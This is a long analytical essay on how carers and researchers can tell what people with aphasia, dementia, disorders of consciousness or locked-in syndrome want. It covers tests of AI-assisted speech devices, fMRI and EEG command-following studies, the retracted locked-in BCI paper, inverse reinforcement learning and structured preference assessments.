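| Swap in another user's profile | Tone may change, but content stays | She acquires the other user's tastes and history |

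Hiding the context from the model gives the least clear result, because the model may need context to tell "pills" from "bills". A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that it was inventing the person's messages. Giving the model false context is a better way to separate the person's message from the model's guess. If the person has seen a boat, the tester tells the model that she has been looking at dogs, and the model still produces "boat", the word almost certainly came from her.

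The noise test has a precedent in the brain-recording study whose decoder scored above chance on a file of zeros. Realistic noise, such as her eye movements from another day, would be a harder test, because software that rejects a blank signal might still turn noise into a sentence.

A message can be accurate about a person without being what they meant to say, and swapping profiles would catch this mistake. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher with a speech impairment who types to communicate, trained a language model on seven months of his own conversations. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how he began to recount his family history and the model completed the story after a couple of words. The details were correct, though he had mentioned them only once or twice before. But the model could have produced them from its training even if he had been about to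 say something else.

These tests can also measure how much the user contributes. If the woman's messages identified the right one of 16 equally likely pictures every time, at least four bits of information in each message would have come from her. But passing would show only that she can convey simple facts through the device. A long message about her medical treatment could still come mostly from the model.

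A failed test shows only that her message did not get through this device on this occasion, not that she has nothing to say. She may have been tired or misunderstood the question, or she may know what she wants but be unable to name pictures. The Dublin patient with aphasia might have failed any test that relied on words, yet she understood her situation well enough to want to go home. After a failure, a tester should try an easier question or a simpler way to answer, such as pointing to one of two objects.

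People who can't follow instructions couldn't take the picture test, but testers could still learn something about their devices from the noise and profile tests. If an aid attributes sentences to a man with advanced dementia, and the sentences stay just as plausible when testers feed the aid a stranger's signal, they aren't evidence of what he wants.

### Starting a sentence and steering it

A person can convey information through a device and still have little control over how it speaks for her. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg et al., 2024) draws on a distinction by the philosophers Maslen and Rainey between two kinds of control. A user has executory control if she can decide whether something is said by selecting, starting and stopping a message. She has guidance control if she can adjust the content of the message as it develops.

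A person who picks "I'd like to go home" from a menu has executory control. If she spells it out letter by letter, she also has guidance control, because she can still change "home" to "hospital" halfway through.

A BCI can provide executory control in several ways. It can wait for a "go" signal, such as an attempted hand movement, which a decoder can reliably distinguish from attempted speech. It can also show or play a draft privately and let the user decide whether to release it. A veto lets the user stop a sentence in progress, but it is doubtful whether this counts as guidance, since stopping a sentence doesn't produce the intended one.

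Guidance control is harder to build because the user would need continuous feedback while the device speaks, which requires very fast decoding. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that this would probably require more help from predictive algorithms, which could make the speech less faithful to what the user meant. In *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024) describe a simpler proposal, which is to let users choose between language models, such as a formal and an informal one.

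The acceptable delay depends on what the user is doing. Freudenburg and colleagues suggest putting accuracy first when she is stating a care need, and speed and fluency first when she is expressing opinions or feelings. Pausing to check each sentence would spoil a joke, but it is worthwhile when she is consenting to an operation.

### What approval is worth

Many systems treat a message as the user's own if she approves it. Maslen and Rainey use "ownership" to mean that a user sufficiently endorses the device's speech, so by their standard she can own a sentence she did not compose.

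In his diary, Weinberg recalls describing a piece of research when his model suggested "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He accepted the phrase because it was accurate and helpful, although he had not initially intended to say it. During three months with the app, he accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, and in 114 of those he accepted every suggested word. Weinberg and colleagues interpret this as strong alignment between the model's output and his intent. But the diary entry shows that a user can accept a whole phrase he had not planned to say, so an acceptance log can't measure how often the model predicted what he intended to say.

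The boundary is blurred partly because people often work out what they mean as they speak. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues give the example of a user with only a rough idea who reads a suggestion and thinks, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" Approval then looks like a modest form of authorship, much like accepting an editor's change. It is more convincing if the user could easily have rejected the suggestion and often rejects others. Weinberg could easily reject suggestions, and he turned down 738 and accepted two while helping a friend debug code.

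He also welcomed the help in research meetings, where the suggestions let him express richer ideas with less effort and, he felt, made him "shine". When he explained his work to a Venezuelan acquaintance, he typed 8 of the message's 25 words, and the model supplied the rest in his usual mixture of Spanish and English. He thought the message described his work correctly and sounded like him. He had kept swearing and dark humour out of the training data because he wanted to decide for himself when to use them.

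Other people were less sure whose words they were reading. One friend told Weinberg, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Zisk and Niemeijer (2025), in *Let's Look Before We Leap*, distinguish actual inauthenticity, when a model misses what the user meant, from presumed inauthenticity, when listeners assume that the words aren't the user's own. People who use communication aids faced that assumption long before language models. It would be unfair to make someone like Weinberg keep proving that he is the author of his messages, and testing the device instead can answer many of the same doubts.

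Users differ in how much help they want. Earlier research that Weinberg and colleagues cite found that some would give up a degree of authorship to reply in time, while others worried that the AI would change how they saw themselves. Potential users of speech BCIs have asked for language models that let them express their personality, but some feared that a personalised one would reveal too much.

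All these judgments depend on the user being able to check the text. Zisk and Niemeijer think language models mainly benefit people who are fully literate and find reading a draft easier than typing one. Weinberg and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to literate users without cognitive impairment. Someone who can no longer follow a long sentence may approve it because it looks finished, because she wants to please the person beside her, or because her eyes happened to rest on the button.

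A tester could check whether a person's approval of a suggested sentence shows what she means by mixing in suggestions that are plainly wrong, such as a sentence about a boat after she has seen a key. Suppose half of the suggestions are right. If she approves 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives a 90% chance that an approved suggestion is right. If she approves 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, the chance is only 51%, so her carers would learn little from her approval about what she meant.

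## When does a brain signal count as a choice?

To approve or reject a sentence, a person needs at least one movement she can control, such as a glance or a twitch of the cheek. Some people with severe brain injuries have no such movement, or none that anyone has noticed. *From detection to decision* cites studies in which examiners misdiagnosed nearly 40% of patients with disorders of consciousness, the group of conditions that includes coma and the vegetative state.

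In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative, meaning that she had periods of wakefulness but showed no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking around her house while they scanned her with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are active.

Imagining tennis activates brain areas that plan movement, while imagining a house activates areas involved in recognising places. A typical session lasts five and a half minutes, according to *Improving Diagnosis and Prognosis in Acute Severe Brain Injury*. The patient hears "imagine playing tennis" and keeps imagining it until she hears "now just relax". Analysts then compare her brain activity during imagery and rest. If the expected area becomes more active whenever she should be imagining, they infer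 that she understood the instruction and chose to follow it. Owen's patient produced the same patterns as healthy people.

Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might trigger this activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that further data ruled this out. The design also helps to rule it out, because an automatic reaction to one word should fade well before the instruction to relax. Lionel Naccache, a brain researcher quoted in The Psychologist, asked why a conscious patient with undamaged motor pathways would not move. He also warned against generalising from one woman with relatively little brain damage.

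In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues tested 54 patients and found five who could perform the imagery tasks. They asked one of the five to use one task for "yes" and the other for "no". He answered questions about his own life this way, although staff could not communicate with him at the bedside. Because "no" had its own signal, the researchers did not have to treat a missing response as a "no".

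Answering a question is harder than following a command, because the patient has to understand the question, decide on an answer and remember which task stands for it. *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness* describes how a patient can follow commands without being able to communicate, so passing the tennis test doesn't show that a patient can answer questions.

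### Missed patients and false alarms

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of hidden command-following. It used fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both to test 353 adults at six centres. Examiners saw no response to commands in 241 of the patients, but 60 of these (25%) responded on a brain test. Some of the 241 had shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of the 140 whom examiners had classed as unconscious, 28 (20%) responded on a brain test.

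The tests also missed most of the patients who were known to follow commands. Of the 112 people in the study who did so at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. Bodien and colleagues suggest that keeping up a mental task for several minutes takes more memory and attention than squeezing a hand once. They also used strict analyses to avoid false alarms. In a much smaller study, *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following*, the tennis task detected command following in nine of ten healthy people but in none of the three patients who followed commands at the bedside. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a patient is unaware.

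The 25% figure describes the patients tested, not all unresponsive patients. The chronic patients had survived long enough, and lived near enough to a specialist centre, to take part. The share of responders also ranged from 2% to 45% between sites, and the fMRI and EEG results agreed little more often than chance would predict. Patients' alertness may have changed between tests, or the two methods may measure different abilities, but some positive results could also be wrong.

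Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) tested directly for false alarms in the preprint *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*. They ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings from hospital patients who had received no study command. Seven of the analyses classed between 0% and 7% of the patients as following commands. The other three gave positive results for 14%, 22% and 23%. For one of these three, the share rose from 14% after a single run to 63% when patients had seven runs and one positive run was enough to class them as following commands.

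One of the three analyses treated overlapping measurements from the same command as independent, which made chance differences look significant. When the researchers corrected this, the analysis's false alarm rate in a new group of patients fell from 23% to under 1%, and it still detected 93% of the sessions in which stroke patients imagined movements. Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt the analyses from published descriptions and code, and second versions of two analyses gave quite different results. They say their findings do not show that patients in the original studies were false positives.

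When few patients can follow commands, even a modest false-alarm rate can make many of a test's positive results wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 unresponsive patients can follow commands, and a test detects 40% of them, or 8. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 80, there are 4 false positives, and two-thirds of the positive results are correct. If it wrongly flags 20%, there are 16 false positives, and only a third of the positive results are correct.

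Bodien and colleagues cite research linking positive results to faster recovery, which suggests that many of them are real. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* (2026) reviews a method that measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. It describes a study in which 7 of 50 patients without outward signs of awareness responded to commands. Those seven were more likely to do well later. But a family cannot use a link with recovery across a group to determine whether their own relative answered a question.

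### Completely locked-in patients

Some people with advanced ALS lose even the eye movements that other locked-in patients use to communicate. In this completely locked-in state, a brain signal may be their only way to answer. In *Brain-Computer Interface-Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State*, Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017) claimed that four patients, two completely locked in and two close to it, had learned to answer yes-or-no questions. The team measured blood oxygen with light and trained a decoder on questions with known answers before asking ones with unknown answers.

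The open answers attracted most of the attention. PsyPost's *Brain-computer interface allows completely locked-in people to communicate* (2017) reported that the participants said they were happy. Niels Birbaumer, the senior researcher, told PLOS, the journal's publisher, that he hoped "more patients will decide for life" when they needed a ventilator to breathe. People facing that decision could reasonably have given weight to the participants' apparent answers.

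Two years later, Spüler (2019) reanalysed the team's published data in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*. The original analysis averaged the results over sessions, then tested for a difference between "yes" and "no" trials across 20 measurement channels on the head. Neighbouring channels pick up much the same blood flow, so a single chance rise could appear in many of them and look like repeated confirmation. Spüler checked the method by shuffling the trials at random, which made the "yes" and "no" groups meaningless. The method still found a significant difference in all ten shuffles.

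When Spüler averaged over the channels first, the difference between "yes" and "no" disappeared. A decoder he trained on the data was right 49.4% of the time and did not beat chance on any of 42 days. He did not have all the original data or enough detail to reproduce the team's decoder exactly, so he could not explain how they had reported accuracy above 70%. In *Thought-based interaction*, a commentary on the dispute, Scherer (2019) blamed problems of method and warned that confirmation bias can make researchers too optimistic about new evidence.

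A whistleblower had also raised concerns with the University of Tübingen, where the team worked. The university and the German Research Foundation (DFG) each investigated and found misconduct. In *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), the DFG announced sanctions against Birbaumer and Chaudhary. According to Jordan News' *Brain implant allows fully paralyzed patient to communicate*, the DFG's investigators concluded that the researchers had filmed only part of their examinations, not properly shown the details of their analyses and made false statements.

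The journal retracted the paper in December 2019, along with the team's reply to Spüler. According to the *Retraction* (2019) notice, the authors stood by their data and conclusions. Birbaumer sued the DFG, and they later settled, agreeing that the DFG had followed its procedures properly and that the sanctions would end in January 2023. The court made no final ruling on the facts.

Asking questions with known answers was a sensible message-passing test, but it could not protect the patients once the researchers selected data and used a statistical test that found a difference even in random trials. A convincing version would need a record of every session and an analysis fixed in advance. Whoever ran the decoder should not know the answers, and the test should include equal numbers of true and false statements, because a decoder biased towards "yes" would make any patient seem happy.

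*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient with ALS who used electrodes implanted in his brain. He trained with auditory neurofeedback, learning to control a sound that changed with his brain activity. To spell, he chose a group of letters and then a single letter. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* explains that he had to make each selection twice, once to identify it and once to confirm it.

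Spelled sentences are easier to check than yes-or-no answers, because random letters rarely form a sentence, while a random "yes" looks the same as a real one. This check requires the raw letters, since a language model or a hopeful listener could turn poor spelling into good prose. The study involved one patient, and its leader and first author were the two researchers whom the DFG had sanctioned, so an independent team should repeat it.

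### Asking the same question five times

If a person's answers are only fairly reliable, an obvious remedy is to repeat the question and go with the majority. Suppose each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent. The majority of five is right if at least three answers are right:

P(majority right) = 10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

There are 10 ways for exactly three of the five answers to be right, and 5 ways for exactly four to be right. Repetition improves accuracy in people who are alert. In *See, Hear, or Feel*, six healthy volunteers used a brain signal to choose among four answers, and accuracy rose from 62.5% on single trials to 85% when researchers analysed four trials together.

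A patient's errors may not be independent. If a woman is drowsy, all five of her answers may be close to guesses. If she has misunderstood the question, she may give the same wrong answer every time. The table compares three reasons why she might be right 80% of the time overall, assuming that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. In the second row, she is alert in two-thirds of sessions and guesses in the rest. When alert, she is right 95% of the time. In the third row, she misunderstands one question in five and always answers it wrongly.

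| Cause of errors | Majority of five is right | Right when all five agree | Right when they split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 94% | 99.9% | 80% |
| Drowsy sessions | 83% | 98% | 53% |
| Misunderstood questions | 80% | 80% | No splits occur |

Drowsiness removes most of the benefit of repeating a question, but the pattern of answers gives some warning. Five matching answers are still good evidence, while a 3–2 split is almost worthless. Asking on five different days would help more than asking five times in an afternoon. Matching answers don't protect against misunderstanding, so the questioner also has to change the wording and reverse the question. A patient who wants to keep her ventilator would then have to answer "yes" to keeping it and "no" to stopping it.

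An even better check is a second, independent way for the person to answer. *Single-session communication with a locked-in patient by functional near-infrared spectroscopy* describes a patient in intensive care who answered three questions through a brain signal. The researchers repeated each question five times, which took five and a half minutes, and compared the results with the patient's eye movements. Few people who need such a system could provide that check, but testing it first on those who can is a good way to find out whether it works.

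### Can a reliable "yes" settle a treatment question?

A patient who answers reliably has shown that she can express a choice. Capacity also requires understanding, appreciation and reasoning, which Appelbaum would check by having her explain things in her own words. A patient limited to yes-or-no answers can only accept or reject statements the assessor has worded.

If the 75-year-old patient Appelbaum describes, who refused amputation, could answer only yes or no, her doctor could learn her reasons only by guessing each one and asking about it. She could not say that the question was badly put, or that she wanted to know something else first. On this view, yes-or-no answers can convey a decision but cannot show that the person is capable of making it.

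The case for trying is that many small answers can together give a good deal of information. An assessor could test understanding with ten statements about the treatment, half of them false. Someone guessing would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. A patient who understood everything, and whose answers were decoded correctly 94% of the time, would do so in about 88% of attempts. At five and a half minutes a question, the test would take 55 minutes, which is a long time for someone who tires easily.

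Appreciation is also partly testable. The woman with gangrenous feet who repeated her surgeons' warning might have answered "yes" to "Will your feet heal without the operation?", which would have shown that she did not appreciate it. To test reasoning, an assessor could change the facts and see whether the answer changes. A patient who accepts a ventilator for a week might refuse it for life, and her answers to a series of such questions would show what matters to her. But passing would show only that she can weigh considerations someone else has listed. If she failed, the cause might be the signal or her concentration rather than a lack of capacity.

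A more cautious proposal is to limit the questions. Carers could begin with matters where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as whether she wants music or the light off. Asking about pain is also worthwhile, but strong painkillers can leave a patient too drowsy to respond. Before giving them, carers might ask whether she would rather have the relief or stay alert.

Whether to withdraw life support is a much harder question to ask through brain signals, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. A few reliable answers should not be enough to transfer that decision from a surrogate to the patient, but they should still influence the surrogate. If a patient consistently answers "no" when asked whether to stop treatment, that is a strong reason to wait and investigate further.

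### Answers and passive readings

In all these studies, the patient has to do something to give an answer, whereas passive decoding requires nothing from her. A scanner might record her brain's reaction to a needle, a familiar song or a spoonful of food, and software might label it as pain, pleasure or liking. But sounds and touch can produce brain activity without her cooperation, so such a reaction does not establish that she is aware, let alone that she is communicating.

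A passive reading is closer to a grimace or a racing pulse than to an answer. It may be good evidence about the person, and carers should take a probable sign of pain seriously. It might be more accurate than an answer given through an unreliable communication method. But the person did not decide to produce it and could not have withheld it, so it cannot be consent or refusal. Suppose a decoder correctly detects that a woman is in pain, but she uses the tennis task to refuse morphine because she wants to be awake when her daughter visits. Giving her morphine because of the pain reading would override her refusal.

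A researcher can test whether a signal from the scanner is an answer or an automatic reaction by asking the same question again with the code reversed, so that tennis now means "no" and the house means "yes". If the patient is answering, her brain activity should switch while her answer stays the same. An automatic reaction to the question should not switch. A passive pain decoder has no code to reverse. Its designers would also normally train it on people who can say when they are in pain, but a badly injured brain may react differently, and the designers would have no report from the patient to help them correct the software.

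## Can wants be inferred from the behaviour of an impaired mind?

Suppose the man with dementia pushes his plate away at eight meals out of ten. His carers may conclude that he dislikes the food, but he might have a sore tooth, or be unable to see pale fish on a white plate. He might even be trying to pull the plate closer and getting the movement wrong, in which case taking it away would be the opposite of what he wants.

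A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and on the perception, memory, planning and movement that turn wants into action. When a healthy adult orders fish, we assume these abilities are working and conclude that she wants fish. Dementia and brain injury damage these abilities, so the same conclusion is much less safe for people who can't correct it.

### Planners and rewards

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. They watch what an agent does and try to infer its reward function, a set of numbers for how much it wants each action in each situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines the case where nobody knows how rational the agent is.

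They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wants into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. Her policy, π, is the complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with her behaviour if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Even then, every possible reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

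A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but are useless as accounts of what anyone wants:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the man and his plate |
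|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | He wants nothing and just pushes plates away |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does, so he never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He always does the thing he least wants to do |

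All three pairs are short. Any program that accounts for his behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and these pairs need only a line or two more than that. A sensible account would also have to specify when he errs and by how much, which probably makes it longer.

A fourth pair is more worrying because it is as detailed as the sensible account. It reverses both parts of that account, so he wants the opposite of what he wants there, and his planner works against his wants. The reversals cancel out and produce the same behaviour. The reversed program is about as long as the original, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either.

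The claim that a sensible account must be longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are fairly weak. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating wants from mistakes. But if human brains work by combining something like wants with something like plans, the sensible account could be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. One could also object that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, and although someone could invent a degenerate "law" that lists every event, few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

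Even if this objection succeeds, it doesn't help carers much. The reversed account would differ in length by only a few symbols, and which one was shorter could depend on the programming language. Either account would predict the man's behaviour, but a carer who wants to give him what he wants has to choose between them, and the wrong choice would be as bad as possible. An assistant that knows nothing about the reward has no safe policy either, because whatever it does, some reward function would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

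Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as pursuing them sensibly. Observers can't get these from observation alone. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when she is being irrational.

Most methods assume a good deal about the planner. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) infers rewards from the behaviour of players in a game, and relies on those players being at least approximately optimal. Even then, different rewards can fit the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that adding a bonus for entering a situation and taking it back on leaving would not change how the agent behaves. Varied observations help when the planner is known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement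 Learning* (2026) cites a proof that watching an agent in sufficiently different environments can yield a reward function that works in new ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that variety need not help when the planner is unknown, which is the normal situation with an impaired mind.

Looking inside the mind might help, but it raises a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect, from his confidence, that he will. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read its code to check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided that the variable labelled "cards" stood for cards. Brains have no such labels, so a decoder that passively reads brain activity also needs assumptions about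 what the activity means.

### A plate pushed away eight times in ten

A common assumption is that people tend to choose what they want more but sometimes slip. The usual formula for this is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The number β says how reliably actions follow wants. If β is large, the person nearly always takes the action with the higher reward. If it is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is negative, she tends to do what she wants less. For two options, such as pushing the plate away and eating, the formula gives

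ln[P(push) / P(eat)] = β × (reward for pushing − reward for eating)

The man pushes the plate away 80% of the time, so the left side is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Any reward difference and β that multiply to 1.39 fit equally well:

| Reward difference | β | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1 | He mildly dislikes the food and shows it fairly consistently |
| 13.9 | 0.1 | He strongly dislikes the food but his actions barely reflect his wants |
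| −1.39 | −1 | He wants the food and his actions tend to defeat him |

Ten meals are also too few to establish the 80% figure. A man who pushed his plate away at random half the time would have about a 5% chance of doing so at eight or more of ten meals. Watching more meals would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between the three rows of the table, because they all predict 80%.

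They learn more by changing the conditions. Suppose they offer custard, and he eats it eight times in ten. He evidently doesn't push away everything he is given, which counts against mere habit. But the log-odds of his refusing custard are −1.39, which all three values of β can also explain. If β is −1, he dislikes the custard even though he usually eats it, and he wants the fish he refuses.

Next the carers offer the fish with a lighter spoon, and he eats it eight times in ten. The taste of fish can't have been his whole reason for refusing. He may have found the old spoon hard to lift, which is a difficulty in acting on what he wants, or he may have hated the feel of cold metal, which is a want. Offering him custard with the old spoon would help to separate these explanations only if the carers assume that he handles both foods in the same way.

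Finally they try the original fish and spoon at another hour, and he refuses two times in three instead of four times in five. The log-odds of refusal have halved, from ln 4 to ln 2. He may be hungrier and mind the fish half as much, or he may dislike it as much as ever but be tired, so that his actions follow his wants half as reliably. The formula contains only the product of the strength of his dislike and the reliability of his actions, so they can't tell from the refusals which one changed.

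To rule out a negative β, the carers need a case where they already know what he wants. If he pulls his hand back from a scalding cup, and they assume he doesn't want to be burned, they can conclude that at least some of his actions serve his wants. That assumption is very safe, but to apply the conclusion to the plate, they must also assume that pulling back from heat and pushing away food depend on the same abilities. They may not, because pulling back from heat is partly a reflex.

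The strength of a want is harder to establish than its direction. If β is the same for all his choices, multiplying every reward by ten only changes the units, and his order of preference stays the same. Comparing the strength of his wants becomes difficult when β varies. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method for learning from human demonstrations that allows a person's β to differ between features of a task, depending on what they are attending to. The man with dementia might respond consistently to temperature and hardly at all to taste. A model with a single β would then treat his weak response to taste as a weak preference.

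### Charity and the intentional stance

Philosophers faced a similar problem in explaining how we understand other people. Donald Davidson considered an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker says the same sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter can take it to mean "it's raining", but only by assuming that the speaker believes it is raining. If the speaker's beliefs were strange enough, the sentence could mean anything, just as any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

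Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the world and mostly consistent. He thought this assumption was unavoidable, because if we interpreted someone as wrong about nearly everything, we would no longer have reason to think they had any beliefs.

The principle of charity gives us reason to reject the reversed account of the man with dementia, on which everything he does works against him. But the principle applies to his behaviour as a whole and allows for particular failures, so his carers can't use it to determine whether his behaviour with the plate is one of them.

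Interpreters also have to decide which of a person's abilities to trust. Whoever took the Dublin woman with aphasia to the chapel trusted her word, "church". The people who later gave her pictures knew she had aphasia, so they trusted her judgment and assumed that her words were failing her. In the same way, a dental examination or an eyesight test would give the man's carers evidence about his planner that is independent of his behaviour at meals.

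Daniel Dennett proposed that we attribute beliefs and desires to a system because doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe and want given its situation, then expect it to act rationally and accordingly. When this predicts its behaviour well enough, Dennett thought, the system really does have those beliefs and desires, and we need not find a separate object in its head for each one.

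On this view, we have to compare "he dislikes fish" with explanations that don't mention wants. If the man refuses fish pie and fish soup but eats chicken from the same plate, attributing a dislike to him predicts his behaviour well. If he also refuses rice and mashed potato, but eats all of these foods from a blue plate, poor eyesight is the better explanation. As dementia advances, we should expect explanations based on wants to predict behaviour in fewer situations. They might still predict responses to music after they have stopped predicting food choices.

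Dennett's approach also explains why most people would dismiss the reversed account even though it predicts the same behaviour. The intentional stance presumes that agents act sensibly on their wants. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and so is charity. In both cases the observer's own idea of what is sensible influences which wants she infers, so a carer who can't imagine anyone disliking company may keep looking for another reason why a resident leaves the room.

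### When there may be no fact to find

Many psychologists think that people often construct a preference when asked, instead of already having one, and that the way the question is put affects the result. The discussion so far has assumed that the man already has a definite want, which his carers might get wrong.

Healthy adults do this too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods such as wine and chocolate. They also cite research in which the order of questions could change how people judged their own values. If a shopper would pay more for chocolates after thinking about a high number, it is hard to say which price shows what they are worth to her.

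Such results can be interpreted in two ways. She may have a true price that the irrelevant number distorts, in which case its influence is a fault in her planner. Or she may only have a range of prices she would accept, none of them uniquely correct. Her behaviour is the same on either view, which makes it hard to infer her preferences from her choices.

When we don't know what someone wants, she may have a want we haven't identified, or there may be no definite fact about what she wants. Suppose a man refuses fish because it hurts his tooth. There is still a fact about whether he would like it without the pain, and treating the tooth may reveal it. Now suppose he says yes to moving to a room facing the garden when his daughter asks with a smile, but no when a nurse asks with a clipboard. He may have no view about the room for either answer to express.

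Carers can look for a hidden preference by improving the conditions in which they ask him. They could ask when he is alert, use simpler words, or show him both rooms. If his answers become more consistent as conditions improve, that suggests the earlier conditions were hiding a preference. If he keeps agreeing with whoever is smiling, he may not have one, although inconsistent answers can't prove that. He might also have definite wants about some things and not others. He could plainly dislike cold porridge but have no preference about hospital treatment, which he can't understand.

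The distinction matters for software that reports a probability. Carers who read "a 60% chance that he wants the garden room" could take it as uncertainty about a fact and collect more data. If there is no fact about which room he wants, more data can't make the estimate more accurate. The number may only describe how often he says yes under the conditions the designers happened to choose. His carers would then have to decide on other grounds, such as which room is quieter. Predicting what he would have chosen before his illness is a separate task, and so is deciding whether getting what he wants now would be good for him.

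### Structured preference assessments

Researchers have tried for decades to infer the preferences of people with profound intellectual disabilities from their behaviour. In a structured preference assessment, they present items repeatedly under controlled conditions and record how the person responds. Green, Reid and colleagues (1988), in *Identifying reinforcers for persons with profound handicaps*, recorded whether seven people approached each item. Preferences varied from person to person, and the results did not match what staff thought the participants liked.

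A person may approach an item out of curiosity or through an automatic movement, so researchers often also test whether she will do something to get it, such as press a switch. If she will, they call the item a reinforcer. As in the carers' experiments with the spoon and the custard, the attributed want has to predict behaviour in a new situation. In a later study by members of the same team, Green et al. found that highly preferred items were likely to work as reinforcers and that other items did not. The preferences also tended to last. Staff opinion again failed to match the assessment, though it sometimes helped researchers choose which items to test.

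In *Passive and Active Approach Responses in Preference Assessment for Children*, Spevack, Wright and colleagues (2008) studied three children with profound multiple disabilities who could hardly move. The researchers presented up to 12 activities, including music, a scented candle and a hand rub, ten times each and watched for up to a minute each time. Because the children rarely reached for anything, the researchers also counted looking, turning towards the activity and signs of happiness such as smiling.

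The children's responses differed clearly between activities. One boy responded positively every time someone rubbed his hands while talking to him, but never to a warm facecloth. Before the assessments finished, the children's teacher, who had known them for three years on average, ranked the activities by how much she thought each child liked them. The correlations between her rankings and the children's responses were 0.05, 0.32 and −0.08, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no agreement.

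The teacher's rankings poorly predicted what the children did. Spevack and colleagues report that earlier studies also found poor agreement between carers' opinions and direct assessment. The teacher may still have known things that the assessment missed, since a minute with an experimenter in a quiet room is a narrow sample of a child's life.

The switch test gave mixed results. One girl pressed a switch 0.43 times a minute for her top-ranked activity, a musical toy, and 0.1 times for her lowest-ranked one. A boy who had responded to a flashlight in 82% of trials and to a hand rub in only 8% pressed at nearly the same rate for both. Most of his positive responses were looking or turning towards something. A light in the face attracts attention whether or not a child enjoys it, so his looking may have been more an orienting response than a sign of what he liked. The test had no baseline,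 so it is also possible that neither activity made him press more than he otherwise would.

Two observers agreed almost perfectly about what the children did, so careless recording is not the main problem. But their agreement doesn't show whether looking at something is a sign of liking it.

The method works less well for people who move less. Spevack and colleagues describe a 1996 study that found strong preferences in all five participants who moved a lot, but in only two of the ten with minimal movement. The preferred items worked as reinforcers for four of the five and for neither of the two. The evidence base is also small. Logan and Gast's 2001 review, *Conducting Preference Assessments and Reinforcer Testing for Individuals With Profound Multiple Disabilities*, drew on 13 published studies that both assessed preferences and tested reinforcers in this group.

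People with dementia may choose items in a preference assessment out of politeness. Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026), in *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, worked with four care-home residents aged 80 to 96, all of whom could speak in full sentences. One resident, Dorothy, chose a drawing pad and pens, but they were still unused when the researchers returned. She also kept offering the researchers tea, so she may have picked items to avoid offending them. In an adapted version of the assessment, the researchers told her that they had not bought the items and that nobody would mind if she disliked them.

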